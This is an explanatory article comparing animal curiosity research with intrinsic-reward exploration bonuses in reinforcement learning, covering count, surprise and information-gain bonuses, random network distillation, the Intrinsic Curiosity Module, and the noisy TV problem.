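# Biological curiosity compared with intrinsic-reward bonuses in reinforcement learning

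## What curiosity is and what an intrinsic reward is

Curiosity is the drive to find things out, including things that bring the finder no food, money or safety. People finish novels to learn what happens to fictional characters, and rats that are free to explore a maze prefer the parts they do not know. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, has a device that resembles this drive, called an intrinsic reward or bonus. It is a number that the program computes from its own experience and adds to the reward from the task, usually so that it will try things that have not yet led to a reward. The two fields share much of their vocabulary (novelty, surprise, boredom, play), and some psychologists now borrow their theories of curiosity from robotics. How similar the drive and the device are depends largely on what is meant by curiosity.

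Psychologists do not agree on what curiosity is. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, describe a common view that curiosity is information-seeking with an internal motive. On this view, someone who pays a small price to see how a gamble will turn out, in order to bet better, is seeking information but is not curious. Kidd and Hayden find the view intuitive but do not adopt it, because an observer often cannot tell an internal motive from an external one. They instead define curiosity as "a drive state for information", whatever its motive. The narrower definition is still more useful for comparing curiosity with intrinsic reward in machines, because a program receives its intrinsic reward whether or not the information turns out to help.

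### Learning from reward

In this example, ten rooms stand in a row, with a vault beyond the tenth. Each room has a red door and a blue door. One leads onward and the other leads back to the first room, and the right colour varies from room to room. A program, called an agent in reinforcement learning, starts in the first room without any of this information.

The room the agent is in is the *state*. Going through a door is an *action*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives each door in each room a probability. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, which is just a number: here 1 for reaching the vault and 0 for anything else. Because the environment supplies this number, it is an extrinsic reward. The agent's task is to make the sum of its future rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

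$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so discounting makes a shorter route to the vault worth more. With γ = 0.9, a vault that the agent reaches on its tenth move is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the start, and one it reaches on its twentieth move is worth about 0.14.

The agent learns by shifting its policy towards actions that have led to larger sums of reward. In one common method, it keeps an estimate of the sum it can expect from each room onwards. When it first reaches the vault, it raises the estimate for the tenth room. The next time it reaches the tenth room, it raises the estimate for the ninth. The updates continue back through the rooms until the agent prefers one door in the first room too.

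None of this happens until the agent first succeeds. An agent that picks doors at random has one chance in 1,024 of choosing correctly ten times in a row, and needs 2,046 choices on average to do it. With twenty rooms, the chance is about one in a million and the average is over two million choices. The agent's odds don't improve in the meantime, because every sum it has observed is zero and it has no basis for preferring red to blue. Each added room roughly doubles the average wait, which makes random trial and error impractical when rewards are rare.

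An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from before the vault opens. The total reward at each step becomes

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

where β is a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose the intrinsic reward is 1 the first time the agent enters a room and shrinks with every return (methods differ in the formula). When the agent stumbles into the fourth room, the learning rule treats the bonus just as it would treat a prize and strengthens the choices that led there. Later attempts then reach the fourth room more often than chance would allow, and about half of those that get there go on to the fifth, where there is a fresh bonus. If the learning goes well, the number of attempts before the vault opens grows roughly in step with the number of rooms.

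The weight β sets how much intrinsic reward counts relative to the reward for opening the vault. At β = 0.1, ten units of intrinsic reward count as much as opening the vault. At β = 0, the agent relies on blind trial and error again, and at a very high β it may keep collecting bonuses and leave the vault shut. The bonus isn't guaranteed to lead the agent towards the vault at any β. For example, a room whose wallpaper changed at random on every visit might always count as new.

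### What more data can teach

The wallpaper example depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty, which a bent coin can illustrate. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and an observer starts out considering every possible bias equally likely. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the observer estimates the bias at about 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.045. After 10,000 tosses in the same proportion, the standard deviation is under 0.005. This kind of uncertainty, which more data removes, is called epistemic uncertainty.

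More tosses don't make the next toss easier to predict once the observer knows the coin favors heads. The best guess is always heads, and it will be wrong 30% of the time, whether the observer has seen 100 tosses or 10,000. This remaining randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. How much of it remains depends on what the observer can measure, since someone who filmed the coin leaving the thumb might predict better. A bonus for wrong guesses about the toss would keep an agent flipping the coin indefinitely, whereas a bonus for narrowing its estimate of the bias would dwindle after a few hundred flips.

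Shannon entropy puts a number on how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is

$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the bent coin 0.88, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten 0.47, and a two-headed coin 0. Experimenters use the same measure to say how much information they are offering a monkey.

### Curiosity in animals that cannot report it

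Animals can't tell an experimenter how curious they are, as adult humans can, so researchers have to decide in advance what behaviour would count as curiosity. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) cites a precedent from research on episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. Psychologists once defined it by the conscious experience of reliving those events, which no one could test for in a bird. Clayton and Dickinson instead tested whether scrub jays remembered what food they had hidden, where, and when. The jays did, and Clayton and Dickinson called this ability "episodic-like" memory, without claiming that the birds consciously relived the events.

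Older studies of curiosity did not apply such criteria. Around 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles, which they worked at repeatedly over many days and solved without receiving food or any other reward. Harlow concluded that monkeys have a "manipulatory motive", a drive as basic as hunger, but this term names the behaviour more than it explains it. The monkeys also gave up only time to get at the puzzles. Kidd and Hayden further question experiments of this sort because a monkey that works for a view of its surroundings may expect the view to be useful.

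Daniel Berlyne, whose work from the 1950s set most of the field's terms, separated two motives that had been treated as one in such experiments. Specific curiosity is the desire for a particular piece of information, such as how this latch opens. Diversive curiosity is a general appetite for stimulation, as in boredom. Kidd and Hayden classify the maze-exploring rats' behaviour as diversive and that of Harlow's monkeys as specific. Berlyne himself seems to have recognised both kinds of exploration but tied curiosity only to the specific kind, according to *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* (2026). The first-visit bonus in the ten rooms is closer to the diversive kind, since any unfamiliar room triggers it. An agent with specific curiosity would need some representation of what it does not know.

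For a stricter test, Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, apply the word curiosity to an animal only if its behaviour meets three criteria:

- the animal gives up reward to obtain information;
- the information has no immediate instrumental or strategic use;
- the amount the animal will pay depends systematically on how much information is on offer.

Earlier experiments had come close to meeting all of these. In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) let monkeys choose between gambles for water, some of which showed at once whether the monkey had won. Knowing the result didn't bring the water sooner, and the monkeys couldn't act on it, yet they reliably gave up water to get this information, up to 25% of it according to the University of Rochester, where the team worked.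 Other species, including rats, mice and pigeons, show the same preference in similar tasks. Pigeons and starlings pick the informative option even when it yields a fifth as much food.

The information in these tasks is always about upcoming food or drink, which leaves open explanations other than curiosity. Ajuwon and colleagues review them. A signal that regularly comes before food becomes attractive in itself, as any conditioned stimulus does. If the signal for no reward puts the animal off only slightly, the animal will choose the option that sometimes shows the attractive signal, even without any interest in information. The animal may also use the signal to prepare, by salivating or by moving to the spout early, although that benefit seems too small to make up for the larger losses. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the starling study, argue that the birds are following a foraging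 rule that works well in the wild, where a bird that learns early that a patch is empty can leave it, but fails in the laboratory, where the bird can't leave.

Wang and Hayden avoided the first of these problems by offering information about a reward the animal would not receive. Their macaques chose between options with fluid rewards and could learn the counterfactual outcome, meaning what they would have received had they chosen differently. They gave up fluid for this information, and gave up more when the unchosen option had higher entropy. A gamble that wins half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that wins nine times in ten has less than half as much. In terms of the reward formula, the experiment shows a β above zero, with fluid as the extrinsic reward and bits as the intrinsic one.

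This rules out most of the conditioning account, because a signal about the option not taken does not predict a drink. It is weaker evidence against the foraging account. The second criterion excludes only immediate use, and a wild monkey that sees what was on the other branch can use that information later. A preference for counterfactual information could therefore be another rule that is useful outside the laboratory.

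The finding has also not appeared in every study. *For the Sake of Curiosity*, a master's thesis by Haseltine (2023), gave humans, capuchins and rhesus macaques a three-choice gambling task in which they could look at the counterfactual result. Only the humans looked at a rate different from chance. When Haseltine then made the informative choice worth more or less than the uninformative one, only the difference in reward predicted the monkeys' choices, which amounts to a β of zero. The task differed from Wang and Hayden's, and a monkey that didn't understand the display would produce the same null result. Still, the result matters because Ajuwon and colleagues, reviewing the field, judge that the most convincing evidence of human-like curiosity in animals comes primarily from macaques.

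Capuchins seem even less curious. In *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, the monkeys readily placed objects on a machine that only some of the objects would activate, as long as activating it brought food. They stopped when it brought no immediate food, even though they could have learned what to choose on the next trial by testing an object.

### Three questions a comparison can ask

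"Is the agent curious in the way the monkey is?" conflates three questions: what exploration is for, what quantity the explorer tracks, and how the exploration is implemented or how it feels. An animal and an agent can match on any one of these and differ on the other two. Kidd and Hayden make a related division, following the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who distinguished a behaviour's function from its mechanism, evolutionary history and development in the individual.

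Curiosity and intrinsic-reward bonuses can have quite similar purposes. Wang and Hayden (2020), in *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity*, propose that curiosity exists to motivate latent learning, which is learning without reward, as when a rat learns the layout of a maze before there is any food in it. A designer who adds a bonus similarly wants the agent to learn about the rooms before the vault has ever opened. (Whether curiosity is then an instrumental goal, wanted for what it brings, or a terminal one, wanted for itself, is a separate question.) But this shared purpose doesn't determine which quantity to track. A bonus based on visit counts would get the agent through the ten rooms, and one based on how badly it had predicted what lay behind each door might too.

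It is hard to infer from choice tasks which quantity an animal values. An animal that values the removal of uncertainty for its own sake should value bad news as much as good news, because both remove it. Rats come close to this, since they prefer the informative option even when no conspicuous signal announces food. Pigeons lose interest when the only clear signal is for a bad outcome. So although both species choose information in the standard task, they may be responding to different things. Even the monkeys in the Blanchard experiment wanted advance news more when the stakes were higher. Entropy alone would not predict this, because a gamble at even odds carries 1 bit whatever the size of the prize.

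When the roundworm *C. elegans* is put on a new patch, it searches nearby for about 15 minutes and then abruptly sets off on long, directed runs. Kidd and Hayden report that this strategy maximises a combination of expected reward and information about reward, which is the same general form as the agent's formula. The worm has only 302 neurons, and a network of three could plausibly carry out the strategy. Tracking the same quantity is therefore poor evidence of having the same experience, for worms or for software.

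In the monkeys, by contrast, behaviour fits the formula but at least part of the brain does not. Blanchard and colleagues' animals chose as if they were adding the value of information to the value of water. But the neurons the team recorded in one area of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps to assess options, showed no systematic tendency to combine the two values. The addition may happen elsewhere in the brain, whereas an agent does it in one line of code.

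## Novelty, surprise and information gain as formulas

The formula for total reward doesn't specify how the agent computes the intrinsic term, which most designers base on one of three quantities. *Novelty* is how rarely the agent has encountered a state. *Surprise* is how improbable an observation was, given what the agent expected after its last action. *Information gain* is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. All three are high in an unfamiliar place and start to differ only as the agent gets used to it.

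A lamp with two levers is enough to show those differences. Lever A always lights the lamp, and lever B lights it on the toss of a fair coin. The learner doesn't know this, and for each lever it estimates the probability of light as

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}$$

This rule gives 1/2 for lever A before the first pull, 2/3 after it and 101/102 after the hundredth. It follows from Bayes' theorem if the learner starts out considering every probability equally likely, as the observer of the bent coin does.

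### Three bonuses for two levers

The simplest novelty bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has played a given slot machine. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, derived it by simplifying interval estimation, a strategy for choosing among such machines. The agent computes a confidence interval for each machine's average payoff and plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. That machine is about as good as any if its interval is narrow, and the agent learns something by playing it if the interval is wide.

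These intervals narrow with the square root of the number of plays, just as a hundred times as many tosses made the estimate of the bent coin ten times as precise. Adding β/√N to an action's estimated value therefore has much the same effect as using the top of the interval. Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, an agent with this bonus will act clearly worse than the best policy on only a limited number of steps. This limit grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, among other things, whereas the number of attempts that random trial and error took in the ten rooms doubled with every room.

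The surprise of an outcome is −log₂ p̂, where p̂ is the probability the learner had assigned to it. An outcome the learner was sure of has a surprise of 0 bits, and one it gave even odds has 1 bit. Once the learner's estimates are right, the average surprise of a lever equals the entropy of its outcomes.

Information gain compares the learner's belief about the lever's true probability θ before a pull with its belief afterwards. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the pull leaves the belief unchanged:

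$$D_{KL} = \int p_{\text{new}}(\theta)\,\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

For this learner the integral works out to

$$\log_2\frac{N+2}{m+1} \;-\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{k=m+2}^{N+2}\frac{1}{k}$$

where m is the number of earlier pulls that had the same result as the new one. The first term is the surprise. The second is the surprise that the same result would still carry, on average, under the learner's revised belief. Information gain is thus the part of the surprise that the learner can get rid of by learning from it.

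The table below gives each bonus for the next pull, with β = 1. The bonuses for lever B are averages over the two possible results of the next coin flip, calculated as if the lamp lit on half of the first 10 pulls and half of the first 100.

| Pulls so far | Count bonus, either lever | Surprise on A (bits) | Surprise on B (bits) | Information gain on A (bits) | Information gain on B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
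| 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.00007 | 0.007 |

The count bonus is the same for both levers because it does not depend on what the lamp does. Surprise on B stays at 1 bit however often the agent pulls it, and by the hundredth pull it is about 70 times the surprise on A. A surprise bonus therefore favours B permanently, as it did the bent coin. An information-gain bonus would also favour B at first, with better reason, because a coin's bias takes longer to learn than a certain outcome. After 100 pulls, less than a hundredth of the surprise on B is information gain, and the rest comes from the coin's randomness.

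### Fifty pictures in place of the coin

Suppose lever B now shows one of 50 pictures at random. The designer can count either pulls or pictures, and the choice matters much more than it did with the lamp. A bonus based on pulls of B falls to 0.10 after 100 pulls, as before. By then the average picture has appeared only twice, so a bonus based on pictures is still about 0.71. It takes about 5,000 pulls to fall to 0.10, because each pull adds to just one of the 50 counts. After the same number of pulls, the picture bonus is roughly √50, or seven, times the pull bonus. Lever A always lights the same lamp, so every pull of A adds to the same count, and an agent that counts what it sees will prefer B for a long time.

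Surprise on the new lever B settles at log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. Information gain falls more slowly than it did with the coin, since the learner has 50 probabilities to estimate. A learner that knows there are 50 pictures and starts with one imaginary sighting of each still gains about 0.22 bits per pull after 100 pulls. After 5,000, the gain is 0.007 bits, which the coin reached after 100.

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a similar lever into a task for people and simulated agents, with 50 random images off the path to a goal. They define a state's novelty as −log of its share of all observations. Novelty defined this way doesn't fade with practice. A picture that makes up 2% of everything the agent sees has a novelty of 5.6 bits whether the agent has seen it ten times or ten thousand.

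Modirshanechi and colleagues' measure of information gain also differs from the one in the table, because it compares the agent's predictions before and after an observation, not its beliefs about θ. By that measure, a pull of the original coin lever yields 0.0043 bits after 10 pulls and 0.00007 bits after 100. In their simulations, all three bonuses helped agents search for the goal. The median agent first found it in 57 actions with information gain, 68 with novelty and 74 with surprise, compared with 236 for agents that acted at random. Only the agents rewarded for information gain later became less likely to seek out the random images.

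### Counting states that never repeat

A table of counts works for levers, but not for an agent whose input is a camera image or a list of joint angles. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose states and actions have 26 dimensions. With only ten bins per dimension, the table needs 10²⁶ entries. Almost every count would be zero, so almost every state would look equally new.

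Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible screen of a video game based on the screens the agent has met so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model behaved like a table of counts, with N̂ sightings of this screen out of n̂ in total, those probabilities would be N̂/n̂ and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving the two equations gives

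$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For example, if seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.0200 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2, the same as for a picture that has appeared twice in 100 pulls. The model gives some probability to new screens that resemble old ones, so a slightly different view of a familiar room gets a pseudo-count above zero.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in proportion to the real count but stayed well below it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the method requires the model to learn more slowly over time. If each observation moved the probability by the same fraction of the remaining distance to 1, the pseudo-count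 would level off and the bonus would never fade.

Pseudo-counts also connect novelty to information gain. Bellemare and colleagues proved that if seeing a screen never lowers the probability a density model assigns to it, the information gained about the model is at most 1/N̂ (in natural-log units). Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus capped at β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Uncertainty about an action's payoff shrinks only as 1/√N, so an agent whose bonus shrinks faster may abandon an action whose payoff it still knows poorly. The rapid decline of information gain is attractive on lever B but can reduce the extrinsic reward the agent earns elsewhere.

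Random network distillation dispenses with the density model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describe a procedure that needs only two neural networks:

1. The designer gives one network, the target, random weights and never trains it.
2. For each observation x, the target computes a list of numbers f(x), which is arbitrary but always the same for the same x.
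3. The other network, the predictor, computes an estimate f̂(x), and the agent receives the squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² as its bonus.
4. The training program adjusts the predictor to reduce this error, so similar observations earn a smaller bonus next time.

In a test with handwritten digits, the error on a digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, which is how a novelty bonus should behave. The coin on lever B causes no trouble because the predictor never has to forecast the toss. It receives the image of the lamp as input and only has to reproduce the target's numbers for it. However, it must learn each of the 50 pictures, so its bonus should fade about as slowly as one that counts pictures.

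The size of the error varies greatly between games and over the course of training, so Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary. They also estimate future intrinsic and extrinsic reward separately, so the intrinsic sum can continue past the end of a game. An agent that risks dying to reach a secret room therefore still counts what it might discover in later games. They end the extrinsic sum with each game because the agent might otherwise repeatedly collect an easy early reward, die and start again.

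These methods became known for their results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level and very few rewards. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. In 2016, the pseudo-count agent learned to visit 15 rooms. In 2018, random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human player, but it found no positive reward in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game.

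### Surprise as prediction error

A neural network that predicts the next image usually outputs a single forecast without a probability. If the designer treats this forecast as the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed spread, −log p equals the squared prediction error, apart from a scale factor and a constant. Designers therefore commonly use squared error as a measure of surprise. Applied to raw pixels, it leads to odd behaviour. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so the leaves would stay interesting forever even though they don't affect the agent.

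Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module first learns which features of the image matter. An encoder turns each image s into a list of features φ(s). An *inverse model* receives the features from before and after an action and has to work out which action the agent took. Leaves don't help with this task, so the encoder has no reason to represent them. A *forward model* then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the bonus:

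$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where η is a scaling factor. With no other reward, an agent with this bonus got through a good part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

This filter can screen out randomness unrelated to the agent's actions, but not randomness that the agent sets off itself. The two levers are an example of the second kind. An unlit lamp means the agent must have pulled B, so the lamp helps the inverse model infer the action, and the encoder will represent it. If a lit lamp counts as 1 and an unlit one as 0, the forward model's best forecast for B is 0.5. Its squared error is then 0.25 on every pull of B, while its error on A goes to zero.

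### Approximating information gain

Exact information gain is easy to compute for a lever. For a neural network, it would require a probability distribution over all the weights and an exact update of that distribution after every step, which is generally intractable. Houthooft and colleagues approximate it with VIME, which gives each weight of the network that predicts the environment a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. After each step, the program estimates how the new observation would shift these means and standard deviations, and the bonus is the divergence between the new distribution and the old one.

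VIME also divides this divergence by a typical recent value. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this has the same effect, since differences between the gains disappear once the model has learned everything. For the two levers, the difference does shrink, but the ratio of B's gain to A's grows from about 2 after one pull of each to about 100 after 100 pulls of each. Rescaling could therefore preserve a preference for B after the gain has become negligible. On simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as getting an underpowered car out of a valley, VIME did significantly better than agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements, which almost never reached the goal.

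An approximation that takes less computation is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five forward models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions. Where the agent hasn't explored, the models have no training data and their predictions differ. On lever B, all five predictions approach 0.5. The squared error of each stays at 0.25, but the variance between them falls to roughly 0.25/N after N pulls, which is 0.025 after 10 pulls and 0.0025 after 100. The agent can compute this bonus before it pulls the lever, because the formula doesn't contain the next observation, whereas it can compute a surprise bonus only afterward.

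### How researchers use these bonuses now

Recent methods combine or rework these formulas. In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, Meng and Cui (2026) take a weighted average of novelty and prediction error. Their novelty term compares how densely the agent's past experience covers a state and action with how densely early exploration covered it, so the bonus declines in familiar regions even when prediction stays poor. Their agent explored far more efficiently than the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation on Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum task, but was not consistently better on the simpler MountainCar. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target network's output from a normal distribution, which allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus declines. The analysis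 assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, although neural networks tend to treat similar states alike.

Researchers also use these formulas for purposes other than exploration bonuses. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) uses them in a virtual zebrafish to model the animal's behavior. Its version of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module weights the forward error by 0.2 and the inverse error by 0.8 in training, and its disagreement bonus uses three models. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) keeps the inverse model and drops the bonus. A network trained only to predict its own features can succeed trivially by giving every image the same features, and the inverse model prevents this because it has to recover the action from those features.

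The problem of the ten rooms recurs in reinforcement learning of language models. A model working on a mathematics problem writes a long chain of reasoning and receives a reward only at the end. Choosing each word with some randomness varies the wording, but *Count Counts* (2025) points out that it doesn't produce exploration that is coherent over a whole chain. Surprise about the environment doesn't help either when the model works without outside tools, because the next state is just the text so far plus the word the model has chosen, and a forward model has nothing to predict. Most of the new bonuses are therefore based on how unusual a chain of reasoning is, or how uncertain the model is about it.

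Nearly every chain is unique, so counting chains has the same problem as counting screens. *CDE* (2025) describes an attempt to solve this by converting each chain into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its content, and counting the embeddings in each cell of a grid. The embeddings ended up in neighbouring cells, so the counts couldn't distinguish different ways of reasoning. *CDE* instead derives its bonus from the model that writes the answer (the actor) and from a critic that estimates how much reward to expect.

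*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) objects to the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation because they require extra networks, which complicate training at scale. It turns to elliptical bonuses, a standard tool in simpler reinforcement-learning problems. If h is the vector that represents an answer, the usual form is

$$\sqrt{h^\top \Lambda^{-1} h}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

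where the sum runs over earlier answers and λ is a small constant. If every answer had a coordinate of its own, this would reduce to 1/√(N + λ), which is nearly the bonus of Strehl and Littman. With real embeddings, an earlier answer counts in proportion to its similarity to the new one. *CDE* treats the need to invert the matrix Λ as an obstacle in high dimensions, so the two papers disagree about how practical this generalised count is.

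*Count Counts* stays closer to the original idea. Its algorithm, MERCI, adds a count-based bonus to GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. The paper rejects ensembles because they require too much compute, and pseudo-counts because they are hard to compute in large batches. It also criticizes curiosity bonuses for having no guarantee about how they should decay.

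*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) rewards longer reasoning. Its theoretical justification uses a relative of the count bonus, √(2 log t / n), where t is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times the agent has made this one. For a lever pulled 10 times, the bonus is 0.77 after 20 total pulls and 1.18 after 1,000, so the agent eventually returns to options it has neglected. Length is a much looser measure of exploration than a count, because a model can also write more by repeating itself.

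## The noisy TV problem and rewards for learning progress

The coin toss that keeps an agent with a surprise bonus at lever B is an example of the noisy TV problem. The name comes from the idea of a curious agent in front of a television showing static, where every frame is unpredictable and no frame helps to predict the next. The average surprise of an action has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 \hat p(o')\big] = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

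Here o′ is the next observation, p is its true distribution and p̂ is the agent's prediction. Learning reduces the divergence, which measures how wrong the prediction still is, but not the entropy H. The agent receives only the sum of the two, so one bit of surprise from a coin flip earns the same reward as one bit from a door it hasn't yet learned to predict.

### From a remark in 1991 to a television in a maze

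Jürgen Schmidhuber described the difficulty soon after he proposed rewarding prediction errors. In his first design, a network called the world model predicted the results of a controller's actions, and the controller received a reward whenever the predictions were wrong. As the model improved, the reward would shrink and the controller would move on to other situations. But *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pointed out that the model never stops making mistakes about the random parts of an environment, so the controller would concentrate on those. Schmidhuber also wanted the controller to start with whatever was easiest to learn, and the size of an error doesn't show whether learning a situation is easy, hard or impossible.

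In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the problem with a simulated television. They had not noticed the problem when training agents on prediction error in dozens of video games, so they built an environment to produce it. This was a 3D maze with nine rooms, in which the agent started in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this extrinsic reward never found the goal. Agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

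Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, whether agents predicted features from an inverse model or from an untrained random network. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

An agent can also fall into the trap when a process is predictable but looks random to it. Burda and colleagues note that this can happen when the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple or the agent sees only part of the environment. If a television picks its channels with an ordinary random-number program, the program's starting value fully determines the sequence, but an agent that can't work out that value still can't predict the next channel.

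The trap can also arise without a designer building it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports one found in videos of a curious agent playing *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car enters or leaves a maze, the banks reappear in random places. The agent drove in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks nor the explosions. It also scored well, since banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the amount of the maze it covered dropped sharply as its score rose.

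### Where the noise comes from

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the next observation as

$$o' = g(s', a) + \epsilon$$

where g is the part that the new state s′ and the action a determine, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the environment works. The effect on the agent depends on when and where ε appears.

If the same noise covers every observation, it adds the same amount to every bonus and so doesn't draw the agent anywhere in particular, although it can obscure the differences that matter. A television that is always on in one room gives the agent a bonus only while the agent watches it. Noise that the agent can trigger with an action is more dangerous, because the agent can produce it anywhere.

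A remote control also gives the agent noise on demand, but unlike static, which practically never repeats a frame, its channels may come from a fixed set of pictures. In that case, the novelty bonus for pressing the button eventually fades, though this can take a very long time. Several experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, as the channels. A count bonus would need about six million presses, or 100 sightings per picture, to fall to 0.10, compared with 5,000 presses for the 50 pictures on lever B.

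In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) compared how different sources of noise affected agents in one small maze. Each agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch of its surroundings, received no extrinsic reward and had to get past four blocks with a marker behind each. BYOL-Explore, which earns a bonus for errors in predicting learned features of the next observation, reached all four markers when nothing was random, but hardly got beyond the first two when the blocks moved at random. When standing still filled the view with random pixels, it repeatedly stood still. Random network distillation coped with the moving blocks, did worse when random pixels appeared in a quarter of all frames, and did badly when the agent could trigger them itself.

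### Remedies and what they cost

The inverse model in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module can screen out a television that is always on, but not one that the agent changes with a remote control, for the same reason that it keeps the lamp on lever B. Burda and colleagues point out that the filter may also discard things that matter but that the agent can't immediately affect, such as the route of a patrolling guard. Because the features change during training, the bonus for the same event drifts.

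*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) instead bases its bonus on how many steps separate an observation from those the agent already remembers. Agents with an error bonus can be drawn to firing a weapon because it changes the view so much. Under the reachability rule, firing gets no bonus because the new view is only one step from the previous one. Changing the channel gets none for the same reason. But the rule would also give no bonus for finding out what an unfamiliar lever does if the result appeared at once. Novelty bonuses have a related weakness. They fade with familiarity, so, as Meng and Cui note, the agent may move on before it has properly learned.

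Ensemble disagreement seems better at separating chance from ignorance, since it fades on lever B. Its main drawback is that the designer has to train several models. Jarrett and colleagues add that ensembles are difficult to scale to large networks and that their members often converge too early on the same outputs. The bonus disappears once the models agree, even if their predictions are wrong.

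Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network with two outputs. For each pixel it gives a forecast ŝ and a variance σ̂², which estimates how far the forecast will miss because of noise. The bonus is the error minus the predicted noise:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[(s_j - \hat s_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\Big]$$

where D is the number of pixels and η sets how much of the variance to subtract. On lever B, with the standard form of the training rule, the variance settles at the same 0.25 as the squared error, so at η = 1 the bonus is zero. For *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2, which would make every pull of B cost the agent 0.25. At that setting the agent has a reason to avoid noisy places altogether, including those that still have something to teach.

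In both games they added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. When this action was available, their agent did better than agents using random network distillation, inverse-model features or plain pixel error, but random network distillation and inverse-model features did better without it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also acknowledge that variance estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar data, which is a serious limitation for an agent that explores. If the network wrongly predicts high variance for a new room, the agent may leave before it can correct the error.

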